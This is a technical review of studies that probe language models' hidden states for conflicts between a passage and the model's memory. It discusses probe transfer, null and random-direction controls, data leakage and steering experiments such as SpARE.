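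They also found a difference that can be measured without training a probe. From about layer 20 to layer 30 of Llama3-8B, the hidden states were more "skewed" when the model followed the passage than when it followed its memory. Here "skewed" means that a few entries of the vector are much larger than the rest, not that the distribution is lopsided, as it would in ordinary statistics.

Zhao, Du and colleagues measure this in three ways. In their standard forms, kurtosis and the Hoyer measure of a vector $h$ with $d$ entries and mean $\mu$ are

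$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (h_i - \mu)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (h_i - \mu)^2\right)^2}, \qquad \text{Hoyer} = \frac{\sqrt{d} - \lVert h \rVert_1 / \lVert h \rVert_2}{\sqrt{d} - 1}.$$

Kurtosis is high when a few entries lie far from the mean, because the fourth power magnifies large distances. The Hoyer measure compares a vector's L1 norm, $\lVert h \rVert_1$, which is the sum of its entries' absolute values, with its L2 norm, $\lVert h \rVert_2$, which is its ordinary length. It ranges from 0, when all entries have the same absolute value, to 1, when only one entry is nonzero. The Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality, similarly measures how unequal the entries' absolute values are.

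| Vector | Kurtosis | Hoyer | Gini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $(1, -1, 1, -1)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $(2, 0, 0, 0)$ | 2.33 | 1 | 0.75 |

Both vectors have length 2, but the second has only one nonzero entry. In how concentrated their values are, Llama3-8B's later hidden states are closer to the second vector when the model is about to answer Taiwan, and closer to the first when it is about to answer Germany.

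Llama2-7B showed the same pattern from layer 17, and the pattern also held on Macnoise and ConflictQA. The outputs of the attention and MLP blocks did not show it, which suggests that the difference builds up in the residual stream over many layers.

Zhao, Du and colleagues found no significant difference in the L1 or L2 norm between the two groups. This is slightly puzzling because the Hoyer measure, which did differ, depends only on the ratio of these norms and the number of entries. The findings are compatible if both norms vary a lot from prompt to prompt but tend to rise and fall together. A small, consistent shift in their ratio could then be detectable even if neither norm differs clearly on its own.

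The cause of this difference in skewness is unknown, and Zhao, Devoto and colleagues leave it to future work. The models might be more confident when they copy an answer from the passage, and a more confident prediction might produce a more concentrated vector. In that case skewness would reflect confidence, and it could give the wrong prediction on prompts where the model is sure of its memory. The published evidence compares group averages across layers, so it doesn't show how often skewness alone would predict the source for a single prompt.

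### From questions to code

Bae and colleagues asked whether a probe trained on factual questions would work on programming tasks, using Llama 3 models (1B, 3B and 8B). The factual questions came with false statements about capital cities and the winners of Olympic events. Some versions attributed the false statement to an authority, as in "The president of [country] has announced that [capital] is the capital of [country]."

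For code, they let the model solve a Python problem, then wrote a notice about a function or operator the solution used. In a typical notice, a function "has been deprecated and removed, meaning it can no longer be called." If the new solution still used the function, they counted it as an answer from memory. The models mostly kept using it. After a notice that a function had been removed, 95% of the 1B model's solutions and 83% of the 8B model's still used it.

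When Bae and colleagues trained and tested their probes on the same kind of task, accuracy for the 8B model rose from 66% at the first layer to 99% at the last on questions, and reached 100% at layer 12 on code. Probes trained on questions mostly failed on code, with accuracy at or near 50% in most layers of all three models. The exception was layers 18 to 21 of the 8B model, where accuracy was 56%, 63%, 81% and 73%. The smaller models did best in early layers, reaching about 61% for the 1B model and 60% for the 3B model.

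The 80.65% score is the best of 76 layers across three models, so some of it could be luck. But pure chance is an unlikely explanation, because the scores rise and fall over four neighbouring layers and the peak score barely varied across five random seeds. The probe was also consistently wrong at some layers. At layer 23 of the 3B model, for example, transfer accuracy was 28%, so the probe mostly gave the opposite of the right label.

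The harder question is what the label was. Bae and colleagues present the experiment as detecting knowledge conflicts, but they describe the probe as predicting "whether the model's response is based on" its memory or the prompt. On that description it is a source probe. Several of their numbers fit a conflict probe better:

- They list their data by whether the inserted statement is true or conflicting. The two question sets together contain about 67% conflicting statements, and accuracy on questions at the first layer was between 66% and 67% for all three models. That is what a probe would score if it always predicted "conflict".
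- The code set has 234 statements of each kind, and transfer accuracy was exactly 50.00% in many layers. A probe that gives every prompt the same label scores exactly 50% on a set like this. With source labels it would score far from 50% unless someone had balanced the set by source, because the models rarely followed the notices.

If the labels recorded the kind of statement, a probe could have reached 100% accuracy on code by learning to recognise the wording of a deprecation notice.

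The source label would not make the results on questions more convincing either. The 8B model answered 99% of the capital questions from memory after a plain false statement, but followed 77% of the plain false statements about Olympic winners, and the 1B model followed all of the Olympic statements. A source probe could therefore score well by distinguishing questions about capitals from questions about sport. On either reading, the experiment gives little evidence that a probe can predict the model's choice on a particular question.

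It is also unclear when they read the activations. They take the residual stream "for the first generated token", which could mean the last prompt position, where the model predicts that token, or the next position, where it has already written the token. The difference matters a lot for a question about capitals, because the activation at the second position may include the answer itself. It matters less for code, because a solution probably begins with something like "def" whichever function the model goes on to use.

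The mostly failed transfer may also look worse than it is, because Bae and colleagues report accuracy rather than AUROC, and some probes may have failed only because their cut-off was misplaced. They conclude that small models encode conflicts in a form specific to each domain, and that a more general form begins to appear in larger ones. This is only a plausible hypothesis, because they tested three models and only the largest has a clear peak.

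### Why the best layers differ

The studies place the strongest signal anywhere from a third of the way through the network to the last layer:

| Probe | Model | Where it reads | Strongest layer | Score there |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhao, Du and colleagues | Llama3-8B | last prompt token | 16 of 32 | curves only |
| Tighidet and colleagues | Pythia-1.4B | last prompt token | 15 of 24 | 87% accuracy |
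| Tighidet's method, rerun by Brink and colleagues | Mistral-7B | last prompt token | 10 of 32 | 0.75 macro-F1 |
| same | Llama-3.1-8B | last prompt token | 11 of 32 | 0.64 macro-F1 |
| same | Qwen2.5-7B | last prompt token | 22 of 28 | 0.76 macro-F1 |
| Bae and colleagues, questions only | Llama 3 8B | unclear | last of 32 | 99% accuracy |
| Bae and colleagues, questions to code | Llama 3 8B | unclear | 20 (counting from 0) | 81% accuracy |

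Token position is the best-documented reason why the best layer for a probe varies. Brink and colleagues trained the same kind of probe at two token positions, using the same models and data. At the first generated token, the probe gave the most weight to layer 16 in Llama-3.1-8B, 19 in Mistral-7B and 21 in Qwen2.5-7B. At the last token of the answer's name, the peaks were two to five layers earlier, at 14, 14 and 18 respectively.

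The studies also probe different activations. Tighidet and colleagues probe what individual blocks add to the residual stream, so their best layer tends to mark where the network adds the information. Both Zhao, Du and colleagues and Bae and colleagues probe the stream itself, which keeps earlier additions. This could partly explain why the curve for questions in Bae and colleagues' experiment keeps rising to the end.

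The tasks also give a probe different information. A one-line statement about Harare and Florida puts the whole conflict close to the end of the prompt, and the model assigns the false object a very low probability. In NQ-Swap, the model first has to find the substituted name in a passage. If the model's choice between the prompt and its memory depends partly on how well it knows the subject, a one-line prompt might make that information available earlier.

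The standard deviation between random draws is as high as 11 points, so the best-performing layer can vary widely between draws when the curve is flat.

A separate method gives a rough check on where in the network the choice is made. Fouilhé and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to each layer's stream as if that layer were the last, to measure the probability of each answer's first token. Averaged over 500 prompts per condition, the probabilities of the passage's answer and the remembered answer clearly separated only in the second half of the network, in every model family they tested. The results of Zhao, Du and colleagues roughly agree with that, as does the result at layer 15 of 24 in Pythia-1.4B. The peaks in the rerun come earlier, at layers 10 and 11, where the probes may be predicting the outcome from things that influence it, such as how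 familiar the subject is, before the network has started to favour either answer.

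## What a successful probe does and does not show

Like source probes, conflict probes can score well by detecting something that merely correlates with their labels. Zhao, Du and colleagues separated swapped passages from originals with 90% accuracy, which shows that the model's activations differ between the two groups of prompts. But a swapped statement such as "The United States declared war on Taiwan" contradicts what the model remembers and is also false, unexpected and a poor fit for the rest of the passage. The score alone doesn't show which of these the probe detects.

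### Odd passages and unknown facts

NQ-Swap replaces the answer in a passage but leaves the rest unchanged, so the new answer may not fit the surrounding text. For example, a passage about April 1917 may name Taiwan instead of Germany as the country the US fought, then mention German submarines. A model could register this mismatch without recalling whom the US fought, so a probe that detected only the mismatch could score well on NQ-Swap regardless of what the model remembers.

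The control is to swap names in passages about facts the model does not know. Those passages read just as oddly, but there is no memory for them to contradict, so the two explanations predict different scores:

| What the probe detects | AUROC on facts the model knows | AUROC on facts it does not know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| contradiction with memory | high | about 0.5 |
| odd text | high | high |

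A score of, say, 0.9 on known facts and 0.7 on unknown ones would mean that oddness accounts for part of the result.

No published study of conflict probes appears to have run this control. Zhao, Du and colleagues do not report it, and related work usually discards the cases it would need. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024), a study of how models resolve conflicts internally, keeps only the questions a model answers correctly from memory. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026), which compares entities shown in images with entities named in text, drops every fact the model can't recall. This filtering makes sense for studying real conflicts, but it leaves no cases for testing what a probe does when there is no real conflict.

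*From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) comes closer. Its benchmark tests a model on three versions of each question with no passage, and keeps only the facts the model always gets right or always gets wrong. It pairs the facts the model gets wrong only with correct passages, so it has no cases that combine a false passage with no correct memory. Adding those cases would not quite be enough, because a model that always gives a wrong answer may have learned that answer firmly, and a false passage could contradict it too. Questions about invented people, or about events after the model's training data ends, would be safer. *MemoReason* (2026) has paired templates that vary how familiar an entity is, but it uses them to measure models' answers, not their activations.

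An easier check is to test how well a classifier does with the text alone. Noël (2026) did this in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* for probes meant to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. A classifier that only counted words separated the test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.993, so a high probe score on those prompts is weak evidence of anything more than a difference in wording. *Excess Separability* (2026), which probes for benchmark questions that leaked into training data, goes further by requiring the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences, as well as a control with random labels.

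A word-count baseline would probably do worse on NQ-Swap, since the substitute names are also right answers to other questions. A better baseline would be a small language model that scores how well each name fits its passage. If this baseline matched the conflict probe, the probe's score would provide little evidence about memory.

### Falsehood, surprise and copying

On most NQ-Swap items that a model knows, the passage that conflicts with its memory is also false. A probe trained on these items could be detecting either conflict or falsehood, because both explanations predict the same labels. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a truth probe that could not distinguish a true answer from the answer the instructions called for, and concludes that a test needs cases in which the candidate explanations disagree. For a conflict probe, these are true passages that contradict the model's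 memory and false passages that agree with it.

| Memory | Passage | Conflict? | False passage? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Germany (right) | Taiwan | yes | yes |
| Germany (right) | Germany | no | no |
| Martin Ransohoff (wrong) | Otto Preminger | yes | no |
| Martin Ransohoff (wrong) | Martin Ransohoff | no | yes |

ConflictQA contains items like the last two rows, because Xie and colleagues kept questions that the model answers wrongly. Zhao, Du and colleagues found a mid-layer signal on ConflictQA, but they report a single curve for the whole dataset. A separate score for the questions the model answers wrongly would be more informative. The best evidence against a general falsehood detector still comes from Laraspata and colleagues, whose NQ-Swap probes stayed near chance on made-up answers.

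A model can recognise a false statement only through what its weights encode, so for the fact in question, "false" and "contradicts memory" are nearly the same. They differ when the passage is false about something else. For example, "Under President Lincoln, the United States declared war on Germany" is false but gives the remembered answer to the question. A conflict probe should therefore classify it as agreement, while a falsehood probe should flag it as false. This prediction also seems to be untested.

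Surprise is harder to separate from conflict, because the conflict may first appear as a low probability for "Taiwan". But a name can be unexpected for other reasons, such as being rare. Researchers have had the same problem with truth probes, which are trained to separate true statements from false ones. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) notes that its truth probes may track likelihood or coherence instead of belief, and *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) reports that Azaria and Mitchell's earlier probes also correlated with sentence length and word frequency.

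*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) shows one way to test whether a probe tracks likelihood rather than truth. It fills the prompt with examples that make the false answer to the next question more likely than the true one, reversing the usual link between the two. Many of the probes it studied failed on false statements written by a persona with false beliefs, and the paper gives likelihood as one possible reason. A similar test for conflict probes would compare conflicting passages that use plausible substitutes, such as Turkey for Germany, with supporting passages in which the correct name is unexpected. No conflict-probe study seems to have matched its passages in this way.

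A probe might also pick up whether the model is copying from the passage or recalling from memory. If the passage says Germany, copying and recalling give the same answer, but if it says Taiwan, the model has to favour one. The control for this compares copied answers with recalled ones where nothing conflicts. Brink and colleagues trained a different probe on their AttriWiki prompts, which would suit this control well. Yen ran a similar test on a different task.

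### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the idea of testing a probe against labels that carry no real information. Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, an earlier language model, for parts of speech. A probe that accurately identified nouns and verbs might have detected grammatical information in ELMo's activations, or it might have memorized which words are usually nouns or verbs.

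Their control task gives each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags at random and keeps it fixed. If "cat" draws tag 12, it has tag 12 in every sentence. The tags have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe can learn them only by memorising words. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
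| linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

By accuracy the two probes are tied. But the larger one can memorise almost any labelling, so its 97.3% says much less about ELMo.

Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that the probe relies on it more there. Similarly, if a conflict probe is most accurate at layer 14, the conflict may be clearest there, or some other difference between the passages may be easiest to read there.

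*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks are unlike any natural task because the best way to solve them is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can learn random tags. Its own method scored 74.48% on them, which would have made it the least selective of the probes compared, but its other tests suggested the opposite.

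A conflict probe classifies whole prompts rather than words, so the usual control is to shuffle the labels across prompts and retrain. The score of this null probe shows how much noise to expect. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), null probes had an average AUROC of 0.488 over all layers, but one reached 0.622. A score of 0.62 at a single layer would therefore be unimpressive in that study, but the real probes scored 0.71 to 0.77.

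Training a probe on shuffled labels can't rule out that the original probe relied on wording. Shuffling breaks the link between the labels and everything in the text, including the wording, so the shuffled-label probe would fall to 0.5 even if the original read only wording. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026), which probes whether a model encodes that a piece of information applies to a request, concluded that its real scores did not come from "lexical artifacts" because its shuffled-label probes fell to about 0.5, but that result does not support the conclusion.

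A better control shuffles the labels in a way that preserves the suspected confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on states taken from different points in a chain of reasoning, where success is more common at earlier positions. It shuffles labels only among states at the same position, so the null probe can still use position. The real probes scored higher than these nulls by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other. For conflict probes, one could shuffle labels only among passages that a separate model scores as equally fluent. The real probe's advantage over that null could not come from fluency.

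### A conflict probe on a new task

Yen tested a conflict probe against several kinds of null in an experiment on fact-checking systems that split a text into short claims and check each one against a source. The model that splits the text might replace information in it with information from its own memory. If this substitution involves the same mechanism as a conflict in question answering, a probe trained on NQ-Swap should detect it without retraining.

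Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct first wrote biographies of 191 well-known people from memory. Yen changed one year in each of the 176 that mentioned any. For example, a biography might put Edmund Hillary's ascent of Everest in 1957, and the model could copy that year into a claim or restore 1953. When instructed to check claims against its own knowledge and correct them, the model restored the original year in 108 of 170 claims that contained either year. With a neutral instruction, it did so in 4 of 186. Yen concludes that the failure to restore the original year comes mainly from the instruction. The probe results below use the correcting instruction.

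Yen then applied the NQ-Swap probe from each layer to the last token of each claim. There were three tests:

- **Contradicting or faithful.** 67 claims that contradict the biography against claims that it supports.
- **Restored or copied year.** 108 claims with the original year against 62 with the altered one, all under the same instruction.
- **Text variant.** Faithful claims from the altered biographies against faithful claims from a second set, which Yen had made vague by using many pronouns. Neither group contradicts its source, so this test shows whether the probe responds to the kind of text or to the instruction that came with it.

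The last column gives the score that only 2.5% of random directions exceeded in the restored-or-copied test.

| Layer | Contradicting or faithful | Restored or copied year | Text variant | Random directions, 97.5th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| 19 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| 22 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
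| 28 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.91 |

The last column weakens the evidence from the 0.94 and 0.98 at layer 28 that the conflict signal carries over to a new task. Yen drew 1,000 directions at random and scored the same claims along each. At layer 28, 95% of the scores fell between 0.09 and 0.91, and the range was wide at every layer. The 0.91 at layer 19 is within the range for random directions.

A random direction can reach an AUROC of 0.9 when the activations for two groups of claims lie far apart, because projecting onto almost any direction preserves some of that distance. Suppose each activation has only two entries, and the groups are centred on $(0, 0)$ and $(4, 0)$, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Along a direction 60° from the horizontal axis, the centres are $4\cos 60^\circ = 2$ units apart, which gives an AUROC of 0.92. Along a direction at 120°, the gap is the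 same size but the order is reversed, so the AUROC is 0.08. Both scores are far from 0.5, although neither direction has anything to do with conflict.

Real activations have thousands of entries, so most random directions would be nearly at right angles to any given gap. But the effect can persist if a few directions account for most of the variation. Yen suggests something like this but didn't test it. Noël found a similar problem in the probes for test recognition. When Noël randomly reversed the contrasts used to build the directions, the resulting meaningless directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores.

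Probes fitted directly on the claims confirm that the groups are far apart. At every layer, they scored 0.96 to 0.98 on the first test, 0.98 to 1.00 on the second and 1.00 on the text variant. Since a linear classifier can perfectly separate two kinds of text that don't differ in conflict, a high score on the other tests isn't enough to show that a probe detects conflict. Stable scores aren't enough either. Yen regenerated the claims five times and the scores at each layer barely changed, but any fixed direction, including a random one, would be about as stable.

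### The last layer

Yen tested 21 layers, and this raises another problem. If each layer had a 5% chance of a false positive and the layers were independent, the chance of at least one would be $1 - 0.95^{21}$, or about 66%. Yen used Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest of the 21 p-values by 21, the next by 20, and so on. Only layer 28 remained significant, and only for two of the three ways of drawing random directions:

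| How the random directions were drawn | Corrected p, contradicting or faithful | Corrected p, restored or copied year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| uniformly | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| following the variation in the NQ-Swap activations | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| following the variation in the claim activations | 0.19 | 0.15 |

The third way is the hardest to beat, because it favours the directions along which the claims already differ most. The paper's abstract mentions only two ways and says the probe succeeds on one, but the results and conclusion cover all three. Yen also trained 100 null probes with shuffled labels at each layer. With 100 draws the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01, and multiplying that by 21 gives about 0.21, so no result could be significant. Yen had decided before running the nulls that the probe should beat them at half the layers or more, and it did so at far fewer.

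Layer 28 is also an awkward layer to depend on because its activations are on a different scale from the other layers'. The probe scored 0.76 there on the text variant, where it should have scored 0.5. It may therefore partly detect the kind of biography or the instruction, though 0.76 is within the range of scores from random directions. Yen did not test whether the score reflects the model's prediction of the next token. The probe isn't just detecting a year at the end of the claim, because it scored 0.99 on claims that end with the year and 0.98 on the others.

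Yen tested whether the NQ-Swap probe simply separates recalled text from copied text. The test used the vague biographies, where nothing had been altered, and compared 308 claims that restate the biography with 157 that add a detail from memory. The probe scored 0.70 at best and 0.665 at layer 28, and neither score beat random directions after correction. At layer 28 the probe scored much higher when the biography had been altered, which counts against that idea. Yen calls the comparison only indicative, because the two tests differ in the content and number of claims.

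### Paired items in training and test

NQ-Swap stores the two versions of each question as a pair. Yen first split the 852 NQ-Swap activations at random, which often put one version in the training set and the other in the test set. With this split, the layer 8 probe was right on 24.4% of the test items, far worse than guessing, compared with 56% when both versions were kept on the same side of the split.

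Leakage usually makes a score too high, but here it can make the score too low. The two halves of a pair are nearly identical but have opposite labels, so whatever the probe memorises about a question from one half gives the wrong answer for the other. Suppose an activation has three entries. The first is 1 if the question is about World War I, the second is 1 if it is about where Nintendo has its headquarters, and the third is a weak conflict signal, 0.1 for a swapped passage and 0 for an original.

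| Item | Set | Activation | True label | Probe's score | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World War I, original | training | $(1, 0, 0)$ | no conflict | −1 | no conflict |
| Nintendo, swapped | training | $(0, 1, 0.1)$ | conflict | 1.01 | conflict |
| World War I, swapped | test | $(1, 0, 0.1)$ | conflict | −0.99 | no conflict |
| Nintendo, original | test | $(0, 1, 0)$ | no conflict | 1 | conflict |

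The easiest way to separate the two training items is by topic, with weights of about $(-1, 1, 0.1)$, but the probe then gets both test items wrong. If training included both halves of each pair, each topic would appear equally often with each label, so the probe could learn only from the third entry.

A stronger signal can outweigh the leak. If the third entry were 3 for swapped passages, the weights would be about $(-1, 1, 3)$ and the training items would score −1 and 10. The test items would score 8 and 1, so a cut-off of 4.5, halfway between the training scores, would classify both correctly. A leaky split therefore lowers test accuracy most at layers where the signal is weak, which can change the shape of a layer curve as well as lower it.

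The leak would raise the score if related items shared a label. This could happen with a source probe if the same fact appeared with three different false answers, because a model that knows the fact well will probably answer from memory every time. Tighidet and colleagues guarded against it by testing their probe on relations it had not been trained on.

Pair leakage doesn't explain the 90% that Zhao, Du and colleagues reported, because they kept training questions out of the test set. It also doesn't explain the 88% at Yen's best layer, because that figure comes from the split that kept pairs together.

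Yen reports a second error that is easy to make. Many models expect a special token at the start of the input. The chat template often adds this token, and software that then processes the formatted text as new input adds another. The extra token shifts every later position by one and gives it one more token to attend to. The original pipeline had this problem with Mistral-7B-Instruct, and the probe's AUROC was 0.534, about chance. Fixing the error changed both the score and the layer that the pipeline selected. Yen draws no conclusion from the corrected result because she ran no random directions for Mistral, but a published finding of "no transfer to Mistral" could have been due to a formatting mistake.

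### How much the failed transfer counts against the signal

Yen's study has one author, and its main results come from one seven-billion-parameter model compressed to 4 bits. Yen lost the intermediate files from an earlier run and had to regenerate everything. Probes saved from that run scored within 0.03 of their old values on the new data, which is reassuring, although the number of contradicting claims changed slightly, from 64 to 67. Yen also withdrew two earlier findings: a below-chance result on Mistral that did not reproduce and a minimum model size for transfer. One person inspected the flagged claims by hand and knew which condition each claim came from.

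These limits affect the exact numbers more than the main lesson, since the random directions show that a high AUROC can mean little on a small set of similar texts. The change of task matters more for what the study implies about conflict detection. The probe was trained on the last token of a question, where the model was about to answer, but Yen applied it to the end of a claim, where the model had already written the year. A signal could exist at the first position and be absent or take a different form at the second.

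The restored-or-copied test also has a problem as a test of conflict. In both groups of claims, the biography gives a different year from the one the model originally wrote, so a probe that detected only the presence of a conflict should score both groups high and fail to separate them. The groups differ in which source the model followed, which is what a source probe is meant to detect. The contradicting-or-faithful test has a milder version of the same problem, because a claim that copies the altered year counts as faithful to the biography.

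The failed transfer doesn't refute the signal within question answering, but it does count against treating an NQ-Swap probe as a general conflict detector. So does the weak transfer from factual questions to code that Bae and colleagues found. Yen compared the probe with random directions only on the claims, not on held-out NQ-Swap questions. The comparison might well turn out differently there, because each question appears once with each label. Differences between topics therefore can't separate the two groups, and a random direction would probably score closer to 0.5.

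A probe that does well on NQ-Swap but fails on claims about altered years might detect only the odd wording of swapped passages, or it might detect a real conflict but only at the last prompt token. Testing transfer to a new task can't distinguish these explanations. Testing swapped passages about facts absent from the model's training data could, because the task, type of edit and token position stay the same and only the model's memory differs. An experimenter could build these passages from news published after the training data ends and apply the existing probes without retraining.

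## Whether the signal influences the answer

Even if a conflict probe passed that test, and therefore did detect a contradiction with memory at the last prompt token, the model could choose between Taiwan and Germany without using what the probe detects. A probe can find any direction that separates two groups of prompts, and later layers may respond to different directions.

A toy activation has two entries. The first is 1 when the passage conflicts with memory and 0 when it agrees. The second measures how much more support the passage's answer has than the remembered one, and is 0.5 for the Taiwan passage. If later layers use only the second entry, the model answers Taiwan. A probe on the first entry correctly classifies every prompt as conflicting or agreeing, but the model would still answer Taiwan if that entry were set to 0 or 50.

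Real models show similar gaps between how well a probe detects a distinction and how much its direction influences the output. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) trained a probe on Llama-3.1-70B to distinguish code headings from reasoning headings in the model's output, and its AUROC was 1.000. When the model was steered against tool use, average tool use was 1.235 with the probe's direction, 0.235 with the difference between the two groups' mean activations, scaled to the same length, and 1.680 with a random direction. The probe's direction therefore had some influence, but much less than the difference of means.

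Good classification doesn't identify which direction to change. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), which studies conflicting instructions, the direction that best separated the prompts raised the compliance measure only from 0.132 to 0.156, while the average of four separate probes raised it to 0.530. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found that probe weights and mean differences classified a medical model's failures about equally well (51.2% and 51.5%) despite their markedly different geometry.

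### What a causal test needs

The basic test is steering. The experimenter takes the proposed direction $v$, adds some amount of it to the activation at one layer, and lets the rest of the model run:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

If the answer changes from Taiwan to Germany, the edit caused the change. But a large enough edit in almost any direction can change an answer, so the experimenter also needs to test a random vector of the same length. If $v$ changes 30 answers in 100 and the random vector changes 28, there is little reason to think $v$ is special.

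It also helps to test a direction by both adding and subtracting it. *Slot Machines* (2026), a study of how models keep track of several entities, steered a model as it answered "yes" or "no" to whether a conflict existed. Both adding and subtracting one of the study's directions made "yes" more likely, which the paper attributes to general damage. Reading the outputs helps too. One setting in *How Language Models Choose Sides* scored 0.276, apparently twice the baseline, but 98.3% of the generated texts were repetition loops.

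Null results also need careful interpretation. *The Truth Was Never Gone* found no ordered effect when it added small amounts of a perfectly decodable truth direction. The largest amount was only 8.6% of the length of a typical activation. The model also gave no truthful answers before steering, so the experiment could only have detected an increase.

Copying activations from another run has a different problem. Suppose an experimenter replaces the layer 14 activation for the Taiwan prompt with the one for the original passage, and the answer becomes Germany. The replacement removed both the conflict signal and Taiwan as a candidate answer. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) avoids this method because clean activations remove the need to resolve a conflict, which makes components look responsible for resolving it when they are not. Testing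 the conflict signal itself requires an edit that leaves both candidate answers in place.

### Detection at layer 14, choice at layer 16

Zhao, Du and colleagues suggest that Llama3-8B first detects the conflict and then selects which source to use, because their conflict probe peaked at layers 13 and 14 and their source probe at layer 16.

The peaks are only two layers apart, which is weak evidence for this order. The source probe had fewer training examples and perhaps a harder distinction to learn, so it could peak later even if both kinds of information appeared at the same layer. Its performance also rose gradually from the first layer, so some information about the outcome was available well before the conflict signal peaked.

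Changing the method can also move a peak by more than two layers. In Brink and colleagues' rerun on Llama-3.1-8B, the source probe did best at layer 11, which is earlier than the conflict peak in Llama3-8B.

Even if a conflict probe reliably succeeds at an earlier layer than a source probe, that order would not show that detecting the conflict causes the model to choose a source. Suppose that by layer 14 the passage gives Taiwan a support of 5 and memory gives Germany a support of 4, and later layers favour Taiwan because 5 is greater than 4. The conflict probe succeeds because two different answers have support, and the source probe succeeds slightly later, once the difference in support has reached the last position. The model can do all of this without representing the fact that its sources disagree.

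Erasing the conflict signal at layer 14 should change some answers if the model's choice depends on the signal, and none if the model only compares the support for each answer. Zhao, Du and colleagues did not intervene, so their experiment can't distinguish the two explanations.

### What SpARE changes

In their follow-up paper, Zhao, Devoto and colleagues did intervene, using a method called SpARE. It relies on a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that converts an activation into a long list of feature values, most of them zero. Each feature has a direction, and the sum of these directions, weighted by the feature values, approximates the original activation.

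They split conflicting prompts by whether the model followed the passage or its memory. For each feature, they measured its mutual information with that choice, meaning how much the feature's value reveals about which source the model followed. They kept the highest-scoring features and sorted them by whether they were more active when the model followed the passage or when it followed memory. In Gemma2-9B, they kept less than 0.05% of the features in the six edited layers.

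To steer towards memory, SpARE removes passage features and adds memory features at the last prompt token. Suppose a passage feature averages 3 when the model follows the passage and has a value of 2 on the current prompt. SpARE removes 2, because it never takes away more than is there. If a memory feature averages 4 and currently has a value of 1, SpARE adds 3. With directions $f_1$ and $f_2$ for these features, the edit is

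$$h' = h + \alpha(-2f_1 + 3f_2),$$

where $\alpha$ sets its strength. Steering towards the passage swaps the roles. In Llama3-8B, the edits covered layers 13 to 16.

The table gives the percentage of exact matches with the intended answer, before and after steering:

| Model | Dataset | Memory answer, steered to memory | Passage answer, steered to passage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama3-8B | NQ-Swap | 27 → 48 | 43 → 78 |
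| Llama2-7B | NQ-Swap | 22 → 44 | 42 → 69 |
| Gemma2-9B | NQ-Swap | 26 → 44 | 46 → 74 |
| Llama3-8B | Macnoise | 19 → 31 | 69 → 92 |
| Llama2-7B | Macnoise | 22 → 35 | 62 → 87 |
| Gemma2-9B | Macnoise | 17 → 36 | 59 → 88 |

The comparison does not include a random direction as a control. That matters less than usual, because an edit that only damaged the activations would be unlikely to raise exact matches with whichever answer the experimenter chose. The size of the effect seems to depend on the setup. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* tested SpARE on the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and scored answers differently. In that test, SpARE raised memory answers on NQ-Swap from 33.7% to 58.7%, but passage answers only from 49.4% to 52.7%.

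SpARE is good evidence that some features in the middle layers influence which source the model follows. It is not evidence about the conflict signal, because every prompt used to select features contained a conflict. A feature that switched on for every conflict, whichever source the model followed, would have no mutual information with that choice, so SpARE would not select it.

Zhao, Devoto and colleagues also tested how steering Llama3-8B towards its memory or the passage affects the conflict signal. They edited layer 15 and then applied the original conflict probes to the later layers. The probes' performance fell immediately after steering towards memory and rose after steering towards the passage. The researchers conclude that the conflict signal fades in the first case and grows in the second.

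But the edit did not change how much the passage contradicted the model's memory. The probe may have been detecting, in part, which answer the model was about to give. In the probe's training data, prompts with supporting passages would mostly lead to the remembered answer, while those with conflicting passages often led to a different one. A direction that represents whether the model is about to give a different answer from the remembered one would separate the two groups fairly well, and SpARE would move activations along it.

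Suppose the conflict direction and the source-preference direction each have length 1, and their cosine similarity is 0.4. Moving an activation 3 units along the source-preference direction changes the conflict reading by $3 \times 0.4 = 1.2$, even though the conflict itself is the same. This overlap would also make it hard to change the conflict signal without changing the preference for a source.

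### Vectors built from conflicting prompts

Bae and colleagues came closer to steering with the conflict signal. At the layer where their probe was most accurate, they subtracted the mean activation on regular prompts from the mean on conflicting prompts, then kept only the part of the difference along the probe's direction. They used 100 conflicting prompts for each experiment.

The paper's steering success rate counts only prompts on which the model did not already give the intended kind of answer. The abstract reports "up to a 12.6% improvement in steering success over a random baseline", but in the results, 0.126 appears as the plain success rate when a vector from factual questions steered the 8B model on code. That table has no random baseline, so readers can't use it to check the improvement.

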